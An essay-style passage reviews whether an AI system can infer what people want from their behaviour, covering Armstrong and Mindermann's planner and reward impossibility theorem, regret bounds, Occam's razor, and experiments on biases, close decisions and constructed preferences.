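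These methods work because the learner knows how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on her goals. Villin and colleagues also consider a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about her task and so behaves as if she had a slightly different reward function. The learner then converges on that different reward function, and no number of demonstrations removes the error. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), several imperfect demonstrators can narrow down the possible reward functions if the learner knows a limit on how badly each performs.

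Nobody has an exact model of this kind for real people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods assume people discount later rewards at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, although psychologists have good evidence against both assumptions. They think researchers can improve these models but will realistically never make one free of error. It would be convenient if a machine could learn how people err from the same behaviour it uses to learn what they want.

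### Planners and compatible pairs

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing a person's behaviour isn't enough to separate what she wants from how she errs without further assumptions. They describe a person in two parts. Her reward function *R* gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. Her planner *p* is a function that turns any reward function into a policy, which specifies what she does in each situation. The planner contains all her skill, bias and error. If she were perfectly rational, *p* would turn any reward function into the best policy for it.

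They then consider the best case for the observer, who knows the person's policy π completely. The policy includes what she would do in situations that never arise. Because a situation can include everything that has happened so far, the policy also covers any habits or changes of mind that depend on her past. The observer can already predict everything she does, so watching her for longer would not help.

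The observer's task is to split π into a planner and a reward function. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy if *p*(*R*) = π, meaning that someone with this planner and this reward function would behave exactly as she does. Theorem 1 has two halves:

- For any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.
- For any planner *p* and any policy π that *p* can produce, there is a reward function *R* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

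To prove the first half, let *p* be the planner that produces π for every reward function. Then *p* produces π for *R*. The second half is true by definition, since a planner can produce a policy only if it does so for some reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their own proof trivial. A planner that ignores what the person wants may look like a cheat, but ruling out such planners wouldn't help, because another planner could respond perfectly rationally to every reward function except *R* and produce π when given *R*. To block every construction of this kind, we would need to say which planners a human being could plausibly have.

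The theorem is much stronger than the results about shaping. In both accounts of Tess, she would rather climb the hill than stay at home, and the accounts differ only in why. The theorem implies that every reward function can produce π when paired with some planner, including reward functions on which she hates everything she does. Observing her in more environments doesn't help, because π already describes what she would do in all of them.

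In terms of probabilities, the observer needs to know how likely the policy is given each reward function, which is

P(π | *R*) = Σ P(π | *R*, *p*) × P(*p*)

where the sum runs over all planners. Without P(*p*), the prior probability of each planner, this quantity has no value. An assistance game usually gets around the problem by giving a single planner, such as noisy rationality, a probability of one. The robot can then learn *R* from what the person does, but it has assumed from the start that it knows how she errs.

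### Fruit in the morning, cake in the evening

Suppose Nadia always has both fruit and cake in her kitchen. She eats fruit every morning and cake every evening. A robot designed to help her has to decide what to serve. At least five explanations fit her behaviour perfectly.

| Explanation | What Nadia wants | How she chooses | What to serve in the morning | What to serve in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
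| Changing tastes | Fruit in the morning, cake in the evening | She takes what she wants more | Fruit | Cake |
| Weak will | Fruit at both times | She takes what she wants in the morning and gives in to temptation in the evening | Fruit | Fruit |
| Too much restraint | Cake at both times | She denies herself in the morning and relaxes in the evening | Cake | Cake |
| No wants | Neither | She follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants | Anything | Anything |
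| Reversal | Cake in the morning, fruit in the evening | She takes what she wants less | Cake | Fruit |

The last two explanations are far-fetched, but the first three describe people most of us have met. If Nadia has changing tastes, the robot should serve cake in the evening. If she has a weak will, it should serve fruit. If she restrains herself too much, it should serve cake in the evening and offer her some at breakfast too.

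Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for changing tastes, 0.3 for weak will and 0.2 for too much restraint. Each explanation predicts with certainty that Nadia will eat cake tonight, so the probabilities don't change when she does, even after a thousand evenings. The robot serves cake because it gives a probability of 0.7 (0.5 + 0.2) to cake being what she wants, and that figure comes entirely from its starting assumptions.

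Watching more of Nadia's life would not solve the robot's problem. Suppose she asks her flatmate to hide the cake in the afternoon, then searches the flat that evening until she finds it. Most people would conclude that she has a weak will. But perhaps she wants cake in the evening and enjoys the hunt, or perhaps she is only following a longer routine. We reject both explanations as far-fetched because we already have a good idea of what people tend to want and how they tend to fail, and the robot can't get that from Nadia's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and they liken the gap between behaviour and preferences to the one David Hume saw between "is" and "ought".

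### How badly a helper could do

A robot that doesn't know what Nadia wants might try to limit how much she could lose. Suppose that being served what she wants in the evening is worth 1 to her and being served the other thing is worth −1. If the robot always serves cake and she wants fruit, she gets −1 when she could have had 1, so she loses 2, which is the most she can lose. If the robot tosses a coin each evening, she gets 0 on average and loses 1, whichever she wants, and no policy guarantees a smaller loss.

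*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the general version of this result, for machines that receive false readings of their own reward. For example, a household robot's reward sensor might short-circuit in the shower and show the maximum. If the readings could be wrong in any way at all, the robot can't tell whether it should stay in the shower or bake cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human behaviour is a similarly distorted signal of what a person wants, if nobody knows anything about the distortion.

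Let V(π, *R*) be the total reward that the helper can expect to bring about by following policy π if the person's reward function is *R*, and let V\*(*R*) be the most that any policy could achieve. The helper's regret is the difference:

Reg(π, *R*) = V\*(*R*) − V(π, *R*)

The theorem states that for every policy π,

max Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, *R*)

The maximum on the left is over all reward functions, and the maximum on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′. So whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

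The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Let *R* be the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst achievable totals, *M* and *m*. The largest possible regret is then *M* − *m*. Under −*R*, which reverses the sign of every reward, the best achievable total is −*m*, and a policy that earns *v* under *R* earns −*v*. So the policy's regret is *M* − *v* if the person's reward function is *R*, and *v* − *m* if it is −*R*. These add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is half of that or more. By Theorem 1, the helper can't use the person's behaviour to rule out either *R* or −*R*.

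Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a related result about an agent that can move between two states when the true goal might be to spend all its time in one or all its time in the other. The agent best guards against the worst case by alternating between the states, which loses half of the achievable value whichever goal is true.

These results describe the worst case and don't imply that a helper will probably do badly. The proof assumes that the helper considers reversed reward functions plausible. A helper that was sure Nadia doesn't systematically choose what she wants less could do better, but it couldn't have become sure of this by watching her.

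### Why simpler explanations are not enough

Similar problems arise throughout science, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data. The usual answer is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. This would help here if the simplest explanation of Nadia's behaviour were also a sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given description. A standard prior based on this measure halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its shortest program.

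They then construct three pairs that are compatible with any policy π and have very short recipes. They call them degenerate because the pairs reproduce the behaviour without explaining it.

| Planner | Reward function | Corresponding explanation of Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | No wants |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Changing tastes |
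| Reversed greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Reversal |

Changing tastes is a perfectly good explanation of the fruit and cake example. It belongs on this list because, when we extend it to everything Nadia does, it implies that she never makes a mistake. If she oversleeps and misses her train, for example, the explanation implies that she wanted to miss it.

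A numerical example shows why these degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Suppose the shortest program for Nadia's whole policy is a million bits long, and a simple conversion adds 100 bits. We can recover her policy from any compatible pair by feeding the reward function to the planner, which is one simple conversion. Every compatible pair therefore needs a program of at least 999,900 bits, because adding the conversion to anything shorter would give a program for her policy of under a million bits. Each degenerate pair can be produced from the policy by one simple conversion, so its program needs at most 1,000,100 bits. No compatible pair can therefore have a program more than 200 bits shorter than those of the degenerate pairs.

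A sensible explanation also has a mirror image with the opposite reward function. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that responds to each reward function as *p* would respond to its negative. If (*p*, *R*) is compatible with Nadia's policy, then so is (−*p*, −*R*), because the two minus signs cancel. The programs for the two explanations differ in length by only a few bits. So even if simplicity led us to a sensible explanation, it would give us little reason to prefer that explanation to its mirror image.

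Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results, given certain conditions on the programming language. But a few bits can matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, an explanation 200 bits shorter than another is 2²⁰⁰ times as probable. So if the sensible explanation were the shortest, Occam's razor might still favour it overwhelmingly over the three degenerate ones.

The mirror image is harder to dismiss in this way. Whether it needs a few extra bits for its minus signs depends on which version we write down first. A program that lists what Nadia wants and looks for the highest number need not be shorter than one that lists what she wants to avoid and looks for the lowest. If one were slightly shorter, the difference would probably reflect a quirk of the programming language rather than anything about Nadia.

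### The part that is a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that Occam's razor leads to the wrong answer depends on a further claim, Conjecture 9, that a reasonable explanation of a human policy is considerably more complex than the simplest compatible pairs. They don't prove this conjecture, and they describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

Their main argument is that a reasonable explanation has to contain a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner and reward function would together determine how far this and every other bias shifted each choice away from what the person wanted. In a degenerate pair that information is trivial, because the person is either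 never wrong or always as wrong as possible.

They also argue that people's judgements about rationality depend on things that aren't in the policy. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If a reasonable explanation has to match such judgements, it must include information about who is judging. They also note that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple theory of human rationality without success.

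None of this is conclusive. A reasonable explanation of Nadia would certainly be complicated, but so is her behaviour, since her policy already determines how much she would pay for chocolate after seeing any given number. Conjecture 9 is about whether the explanation adds much complexity beyond that. If her brain consulted stored wants and then chose somewhat clumsily, describing that process might well be the shortest way to generate all her behaviour.

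A comparison with physics shows the gap in the argument. Physicists explain what happens by combining laws with initial conditions. Someone could instead call the entire history of the universe one enormous law, and the program for this would be barely longer than the shortest program for the history itself. We usually still consider simplicity useful in physics, because we expect the shortest program to use real laws. It is less clear that the shortest program for a person's behaviour would use anything like a reward function, since nobody designed the brain with its goals in one part and its methods in another. I therefore think the conjecture is plausible, though far from established.

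### Choosing another measure of simplicity

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible explanation of Nadia's behaviour, while every other explanation takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in such a language. They restrict it to languages in which a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding the action with the highest reward, are short to write, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. Occam's razor still can't identify the sensible explanation on its own, because anyone designing the special language would already have to know which explanation is sensible.

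Another proposal is to count the time a program takes as well as its length. This penalises the greedy pair, because the greedy planner has to check every possible action to find the one with the highest reward, and each check means working out what Nadia's policy would do. But it barely penalises the indifferent planner, which never uses the reward function and so takes hardly any longer than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a way to speed up the two greedy pairs. If a planner can read the program for the reward function, it can find the policy inside and run it once instead of checking every action.

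Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is almost empty. A rule that the two must be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But we could then combine parts of them into a pair that satisfies the rule, for example by treating Nadia as following a routine in the morning and greedily pursuing cake in the evening. Armstrong and Mindermann add that most such rules they have heard were proposed only to avoid their result.

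These replies cover only some of the ways a learning system might favour simple answers. In a note on Armstrong's informal version of the argument, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the techniques machine learning engineers use to keep their models simple. He considers the proof suggestive evidence that those techniques would fail too, which seems fair.

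### Hidden facts and missing facts

The abstract of *Occam's razor is insufficient* refers to a "true decomposition" that simplicity can't distinguish from others, but the argument is about "reasonable" decompositions, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as those compatible with human judgements about rationality. A reasonable decomposition need not be the true one. People might all agree about why Nadia eats cake and be wrong, or they might disagree although one of them is right. Americans and Indians explain the same action differently, which shows that their judgements vary, but not that there is no fact about why the person acted.

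Theorem 1 establishes that behaviour underdetermines preferences. It identifies the explanations that fit everything a person would do, but doesn't establish whether one of them is true. The regret bound even assumes that the person has some reward function, since otherwise a helper could not fall short of it. The theorem therefore doesn't support the bolder statement that opens Armstrong's informal version, that "humans have no values" unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality. Similarly, the family's inability to agree on why the grandmother ate the burnt toast doesn't show that she had no reason.

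Whether there is a fact about what Nadia wants beyond how she would choose depends on what preferences are. If they are stable dispositions to choose, an observer who knows her whole policy knows all her preferences. On this view, she prefers cake in the evening, and it is false by definition that she really wants fruit. If preferences are evaluations, as Hausman thinks, she may judge fruit to be better all things considered and eat cake anyway. The theorem then shows that her behaviour can fail to reveal a real fact about what she prefers. On Lewis's view, the principle of charity counts heavily against interpreting her as always choosing what she wants less. But even given every physical fact, the interpretations that her tastes change and that her will is weak might tie for best, and her preference would then be indeterminate.

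Armstrong gives an example where it is easier to believe that nothing is hidden. A simple program presses one button repeatedly. When an outsider presses a second button, X, the program switches to pressing a third, and when the outsider presses X again, it switches back. One could say that the program wants to press the first button and X coerces it, that it wants to press the third and X frees it, or that X changes what it enjoys. We know the whole program, so no undiscovered fact could make one of these descriptions right and the others wrong.

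Nadia is different, because there is much more to her than a rule about fruit and cake. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves suggest, using the example of a poker player called Alice, that the process behind a choice might reveal a goal that the choice doesn't. Two women could eat the same fruit and the same cake all their lives, and only one of them might wish afterwards that she had stopped at the fruit, but never tell anyone.

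## Whether evidence beyond behaviour settles the matter

The theorem about planners and reward functions applies to an observer who knows everything a person would do and nothing else. One way around it is to look at how the person's mind produces the behaviour. Most other proposals collect especially revealing behaviour and use assumptions about how people make mistakes to rule out many of the rival explanations.

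### Two programs for one poker hand

Alice is in the last round of a poker game against Bob. She has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. She can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold, which means giving up. The odds suggest she will win, but Bob has been playing very confidently, which suggests she will lose. She may want the money, or she may want Bob romantically and think he will be easier to charm later if he wins.

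| | Alice expects to win | Alice expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Call | Fold |
| She wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

If Alice calls, she might want either money or Bob. Armstrong argues in *Poker example* that asking her may not help, because people have strong reasons to lie about both poker and attraction. Watching her all evening may not help either. If she wants money, she might still go home with Bob as a consolation prize, and if she wants Bob, she might have played hard earlier so that he would enjoy his final victory more.

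In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong supposes that Alice is a computer program whose code we can read. The program calculates

*P* = *a* × *h*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *h*₂

where *h*₁ is her chance of winning judged from the cards, *h*₂ is her chance judged from Bob's manner, and *a* is the weight she gives to the cards. Suppose *h*₁ is 0.99 and *h*₂ is 0.2. A version that uses only the cards (*a* = 1) and calls when *P* is above 0.5 will call. A version that uses only Bob's manner (*a* = 0) and calls when *P* is below 0.5 will also call. It seems natural to say that the version using the cards is trying to win and the version using Bob's manner is trying to lose.

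The code provides evidence that observing behaviour cannot, since two programs could behave alike in every situation and still differ internally. But we have assumed that *h*₂ estimates Alice's chances of winning, while the code shows only that it is a number that depends on how confident Bob looks. If Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer, his confidence suggests that his cards are bad, and the version that calls when he looks confident is trying to win after all.

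Armstrong suggests that the way *h*₂ changes could settle what it means. If the program revises the number in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, then *h*₂ probably tracks how good his hand is. It would also help if the number rose when Alice's own cards improved. Brain scans might supply a little of this kind of evidence about people, though Armstrong admits that most of what he has in mind is still science fiction.

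Even a full understanding of the code doesn't establish what Alice wants without a further assumption. Someone could agree about what every variable means and still insist that the Alice who calls when she expects to win really wants to lose, and always does what she wants least. To reject this, we have to assume that people want the outcomes their minds steer them towards. Armstrong accepts that he needs such an assumption. In the comments on another post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he proposes that people build mental models of situations and mark some outcomes as better than others, and that we should count these marks as the raw material of their preferences.

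The assumption that marks for better and worse in a person's brain show her preferences is reasonable, but it doesn't cover every case. A commenter points out that when one person imagines another's feelings, her brain may contain a model of him with its own marks for better and worse, which are not her preferences. A person's own marks may also conflict. Nadia's brain might mark fruit as better while she plans her day and cake as better when she opens the fridge, and a scan that found both marks would not show which was the mistake.

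### Bets and false beliefs

Many mistakes come from false beliefs, and economists have a way of detecting these from people's choices. Suppose a fair coin has just come up heads six times, and Fiona can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads wins her a dollar with probability 0.55, and a correct bet on tails wins it with probability 0.45. She bets on tails, which gives her a 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 chance of the dollar, when betting on heads would have given her 0.275. If she wants the dollar equally however the coin lands, she must think tails has a probability of at least 0.55. After six tails, she bets on heads.

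This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a result is "due" if it hasn't come up for a while. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, show how knowing about this error helps an observer find out what Fiona wants. Suppose that after six heads, she prefers a bet that gives her blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads to the reverse bet. Since she thinks tails is due, she must like blueberries more. An observer who thought she enjoyed betting on a change couldn't tell from her choice which berries she prefers.

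Bets are still behaviour, so the theorem covers them too. Fiona's bets reveal her beliefs only because we assume that her desire for money does not depend on coins. That assumption is hard to doubt, but similar ones can fail when people already have a stake in the outcome. An investor would be poorer after a crash and would need money more, so she might bet on a crash without expecting one.

In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin point out that any behaviour fits any claim about what is good for a person if her well-being can depend on which options she has as well as on which she picks. Someone who always chooses cake over a painful death might be happiest if death were her only option. We rule this out by common sense. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge how much they assume, but reply to critics that economists who assume perfect rationality rely on common sense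 in the same way.

Another way to detect distorted beliefs is to interfere with what a person experiences. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model someone who chooses repeatedly among options and learns from the results, but misperceives some of those results. Suppose half the meals at a café are good, and Omar perceives two in five of the bad ones as good. Then 70 per cent of the meals seem good to him (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7). He behaves exactly like an unbiased customer of a café where 70 per cent of the meals are good, so an observer who sees only where he eats can't tell whether he is biased.

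The observer could secretly arrange for Omar to get a long run of bad meals. An unbiased customer would stop coming, but one with a strong confirmation bias, who discounts bad meals more the surer he is that the café is good, would probably keep coming. Biechy and colleagues prove that with a long enough run, the observer can tell these two customers apart almost perfectly, if the biased one is already confident enough that the café is good. The test can fail for a bias like Omar's, which doesn't depend on what he already believes. It also works only because the observer has narrowed the possibilities to two kinds of customer and knows how each learns.

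Mistakes about oneself are harder to interpret. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who wants to give birth without anaesthetic and predicts that she will, but asks for it during labour. This shows that her prediction was wrong, but not which choice was the mistake. She may have been unable to imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what she wants, or the pain may have overcome her self-control, in which case her earlier choice is.

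They recommend looking for other behaviour that the two theories predict differently. In one experiment they cite, long-term heroin addicts priced a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who were craving at the time offered more than those who weren't, although the future situation was the same for both. So even people with years of experience seem to underestimate a craving when they aren't having it. This makes it more plausible that the woman failed to foresee the pain, but she might be an exception. Everyone knows the coin's true odds and can compare Fiona's belief with them, but nobody has a comparable standard for how much the woman should have minded the pain.

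### Learning errors where the goal is known

A machine could also learn what mistakes people make by observing them in tasks where it already knows what they want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, illustrate the need for this with a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A machine that attributed this to a taste for immediate rewards might conclude that he enjoys long nights of writing, and delete his draft so he could write it again.

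The researchers tested the idea on simulated demonstrators in small mazes, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, misjudged risks or gave in to nearby temptations, and every type also had a version that chose more randomly. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations. In one set-up, it was given the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer those for the other 1,000. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

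| What the learner assumed about the demonstrator | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Plans as it did in the mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Close to rational and plans the same way in every maze | 86.4% |
| Plans the same way in every maze | 2.6% |

The last row shows the theorem in practice. A learner given only the assumption that the demonstrator is consistent has no basis for inferring that the demonstrator seeks rewards rather than avoids them.

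In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn a demonstrator's biases by modelling its planner with a neural network, but the network was imprecise. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, a learner with an exact model of planning obtained 98.1 per cent of the reward, while one that had to learn the planner from known rewards obtained 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from this imprecision was much larger than the benefit of learning biases.

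That obstacle has since become much smaller. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The network scores almost perfectly on the earlier benchmark and also works on simulated robotics tasks, even when the demonstrations are very poor. They prove that with enough data the method becomes as accurate as the demonstrations allow, provided new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples.

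But somebody still has to supply examples in which the goal is known. In a simulation, the programmer chooses the goal. With people, researchers can set a task and assume that everyone tries to do it, or rely on an obvious goal, such as avoiding obstacles while driving. The machine has to apply what it learned to cases where the goal is in dispute, and Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks. The mistakes Nadia makes in a driving game may reveal little about the mistakes she makes when choosing food from the fridge. Researchers could collect examples of her food choices instead, but they would first have to decide what she wanted to eat.

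### What close decisions reveal

A known bias can even make it easier to discover what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole regardless of how much she values each of the two rewards on offer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, so her behaviour reveals her preference.

Uncertainty can have a similar effect on people who are not biased. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Suppose she assigns a loss of *c* to treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − *c* to failing to treat someone who is. If a patient has a probability *q* of having a heart attack, the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*c* with treatment and *q*(1 − *c*) without it. Treatment therefore minimizes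 expected loss when *q* is at least *c*.

If she treats only patients whose risk is 10 per cent or more, *c* is 0.1, and she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every case had been certain, doctors with very different values of *c* would have made the same decisions, and we could not have detected the difference however many patients they treated.

The theorem gives the number of patients needed to estimate *c* to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ of success:

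*m* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (*p* × ε)

Here *p* measures how common close decisions are. The chance that a patient's risk lies within ε above *c* must be at least *p* × ε, and so must the chance that it lies within ε below *c*. For example, if each chance is 4 per cent when ε is 0.02, then *p* is 2, and 93 patients are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence.

This is an impressive result, but it depends on strong conditions. The observer has to know each patient's true risk given what the doctor can see, which Laidlaw and Russell admit is rarely possible. The doctor has to use that risk correctly. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that she always prefers a correct decision to a wrong one, which rules out a doctor who wants her patients to die.

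The condition that the doctor uses the evidence perfectly can be relaxed. If the observer knows that she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the same formula applies to the risk judged from those two measurements, given a technical condition. If the observer doesn't know which evidence she ignores, the theorem needs a further condition on how the possible kinds of doctor differ, and the number of patients needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If the observer knows only that her decisions are nearly as good as they could be, even unlimited data may not determine *c*.

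A colleague who mistakes every 10 per cent risk for a 30 per cent risk, and whose *c* is 0.3, would treat exactly the same patients, but to him a missed heart attack is only a little over twice as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Bets on patients' test results could expose his error, if we assume that he wants to win them. Researchers can therefore narrow the possibilities a good deal by combining methods that each leave gaps, although the result then relies on the assumptions of every method.

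### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try to change how people answer so that their answers fit a machine's model of them, whereas designers usually try to improve a model that is wrong. Their participants learned a simple driving game in which each move loses a point, a coin earns a point and reaching the destination earns fifty. They then compared pairs of short drives. One could judge a drive by the points it scores or by how close its moves come to the best possible ones. A drive that collects coins while heading away from the destination may score well even though its moves are poor.

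In one experiment with 124 participants, some groups saw how each drive scored on one of these measures, and their answers moved towards that measure. In another, with ten people per group, teaching participants to calculate a measure had the same effect. A third experiment, with nine per group, changed only the question. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly towards points, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference.

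Two follow-up experiments gave mixed results. In one, participants who had learned to count points in the driving game also did so in a new game, but those who had learned to judge decisions showed no significant change there. In the other, the driving game had tunnels that led to random places. A question meant to focus participants on how a drive turned out significantly shifted their answers towards the quality of the driving decisions instead.

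Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change only how people express their reward functions, not the functions themselves. In their experiments, they could be fairly sure that there was a reward function to express, because they had taught participants what everything was worth. Someone who compares two answers from a chatbot hasn't been taught what each is worth. Suppose her preference changes with the wording of the question. Training could make her consistent, and a reward function might then fit her choices very well, but that wouldn't show that she had that reward function before the training.

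### How people read one another

Alice's friends would probably know within weeks whether she wanted Bob or the money, from how she responded when he flirted with her, what she confessed and what she did after glimpsing his cards. Armstrong accepts this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, but he argues that her friends can do it only because they already assume a great deal about people. An Alice who loves Bob could still act in every situation exactly as a lover of money would. Her friends would never consider this, because no one they know is like that.

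People mostly agree about who is angry, and most agree that drink impairs judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions. This is why Armstrong describes learning what people want as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

The assumptions probably work because people are alike. Someone who wonders why Nadia asked her flatmate to hide the cake can imagine making the same request and notice what they themselves would have wanted. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that people understand one another largely by this kind of simulation. It gives them a rough idea of what people tend to want and how they tend to fail. Schwarzer and colleagues cite studies in which people had little trouble allowing for each other's errors.

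Armstrong proposes giving a machine the assumptions that people already use to read one another, which it could then apply to anyone. Another commenter objects that a person's way of reading others is as hard to extract from her behaviour as her preferences are. Armstrong agrees, but thinks that evidence about how the brain represents situations makes both problems solvable.

### Successful prediction and shared error

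Shared assumptions might help people predict one another without being true. In the maze experiments, the learner that assumed only consistency recovered almost none of the reward, but it predicted demonstrators' actions better. When the walls moved, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of the perfectly rational demonstrator's actions. The learner that assumed the demonstrator was close to rational predicted 64 per cent, although it obtained 88.5 per cent of the reward. Predicting what someone will do is therefore weak evidence of knowing what she wants.

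Agreement adds little evidence if everyone relies on the same assumption. A thousand people who judge Nadia by imagining themselves in her place could all be wrong for the same reason.

Some of the assumptions have better evidence, because the claim that people are alike is partly a claim about bodies and brains. A woman who reaches for water when she is thirsty knows that she isn't trying to avoid it. Her friend has the same kind of body, becomes thirsty after the same exertions and stops drinking at about the same point. If the friend secretly hated water, there would have to be a large difference between them that nothing else suggests. In cases like this, successful mind-reading is good evidence of a fact about what someone wants.

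Imagining being Nadia gives much weaker evidence about why she eats cake. A strict eater who imagines it may see a weak will, while someone who regrets years of dieting may see too much restraint in the morning. Each knows from experience that people can be like that. Even if all her friends agreed, it might only be because they had been through similar struggles themselves.

Armstrong goes further and suggests that the assumptions people use to interpret one another are part of what defines human values. A commenter replies that he might think someone has one set of values when she actually has another. Armstrong asks what "actually" means, and the commenter tentatively answers that it means what he would conclude about her after long reflection with more information. On an interpretationist view, there may be nothing further to find out about her values. But if Nadia secretly regrets the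 cake, her regret is a fact about her regardless of what anyone concludes.

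## Experiments in which asking shapes the preference

Since the late 1960s, psychologists have collected evidence that people often don't have a preference before they are asked about it. They seem to work out what they prefer while they are answering, and the way someone asks affects what they conclude. We usually assume that people already have a preference to report, even if they might lie about it or misjudge their future cravings.

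The American psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein did much of the early work. Slovic's 1995 article *The Construction of Preference* borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Similarly, people might perceive their preferences imperfectly, know them directly, or create them by answering. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third possibility. Lichtenstein and Slovic's book of the same title describes people building preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available.

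A constructed preference is one that a person forms when a choice or question arises, instead of retrieving it from memory. Slovic applies the idea to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. It does not imply that someone who has taken milk in her coffee for years has to work out whether she likes it.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

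Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. For each pair, the students picked the bet they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

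Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. If their choices and prices had both depended on how much they wanted each bet, they would have asked more for the one they had chosen. They weren't indifferent between the two bets, because they said they preferred the safe bet just as strongly in these cases as in the others.

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
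|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Perhaps each student had a definite preference and sometimes made a slip. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a simple model. Let *p* be the probability that a student really prefers the safe bet, and suppose that slips in choosing and slips in pricing are independent and have fixed rates. If *a* and *b* are the shares in the top row of the table, and *c* and *d* those in the bottom row, then

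*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*))

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half, so no value of *p* fits the data. The table shows why. The students chose each bet about half the time, so random slips should have produced reversals in both directions about equally often. Instead, one kind was almost fourteen times as common as the other.

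The test rules out random slips, but a student could still have a definite preference for the safe bet and consistently ask too much for the long shot. In later experiments that Slovic reviews, nearly two thirds of reversals were traced to people asking more for the long shot than the amount of cash they would have taken in its place. Slovic warns against concluding that the choice reveals the true preference and the price distorts it, and whether either answer is a mistake is a separate question.

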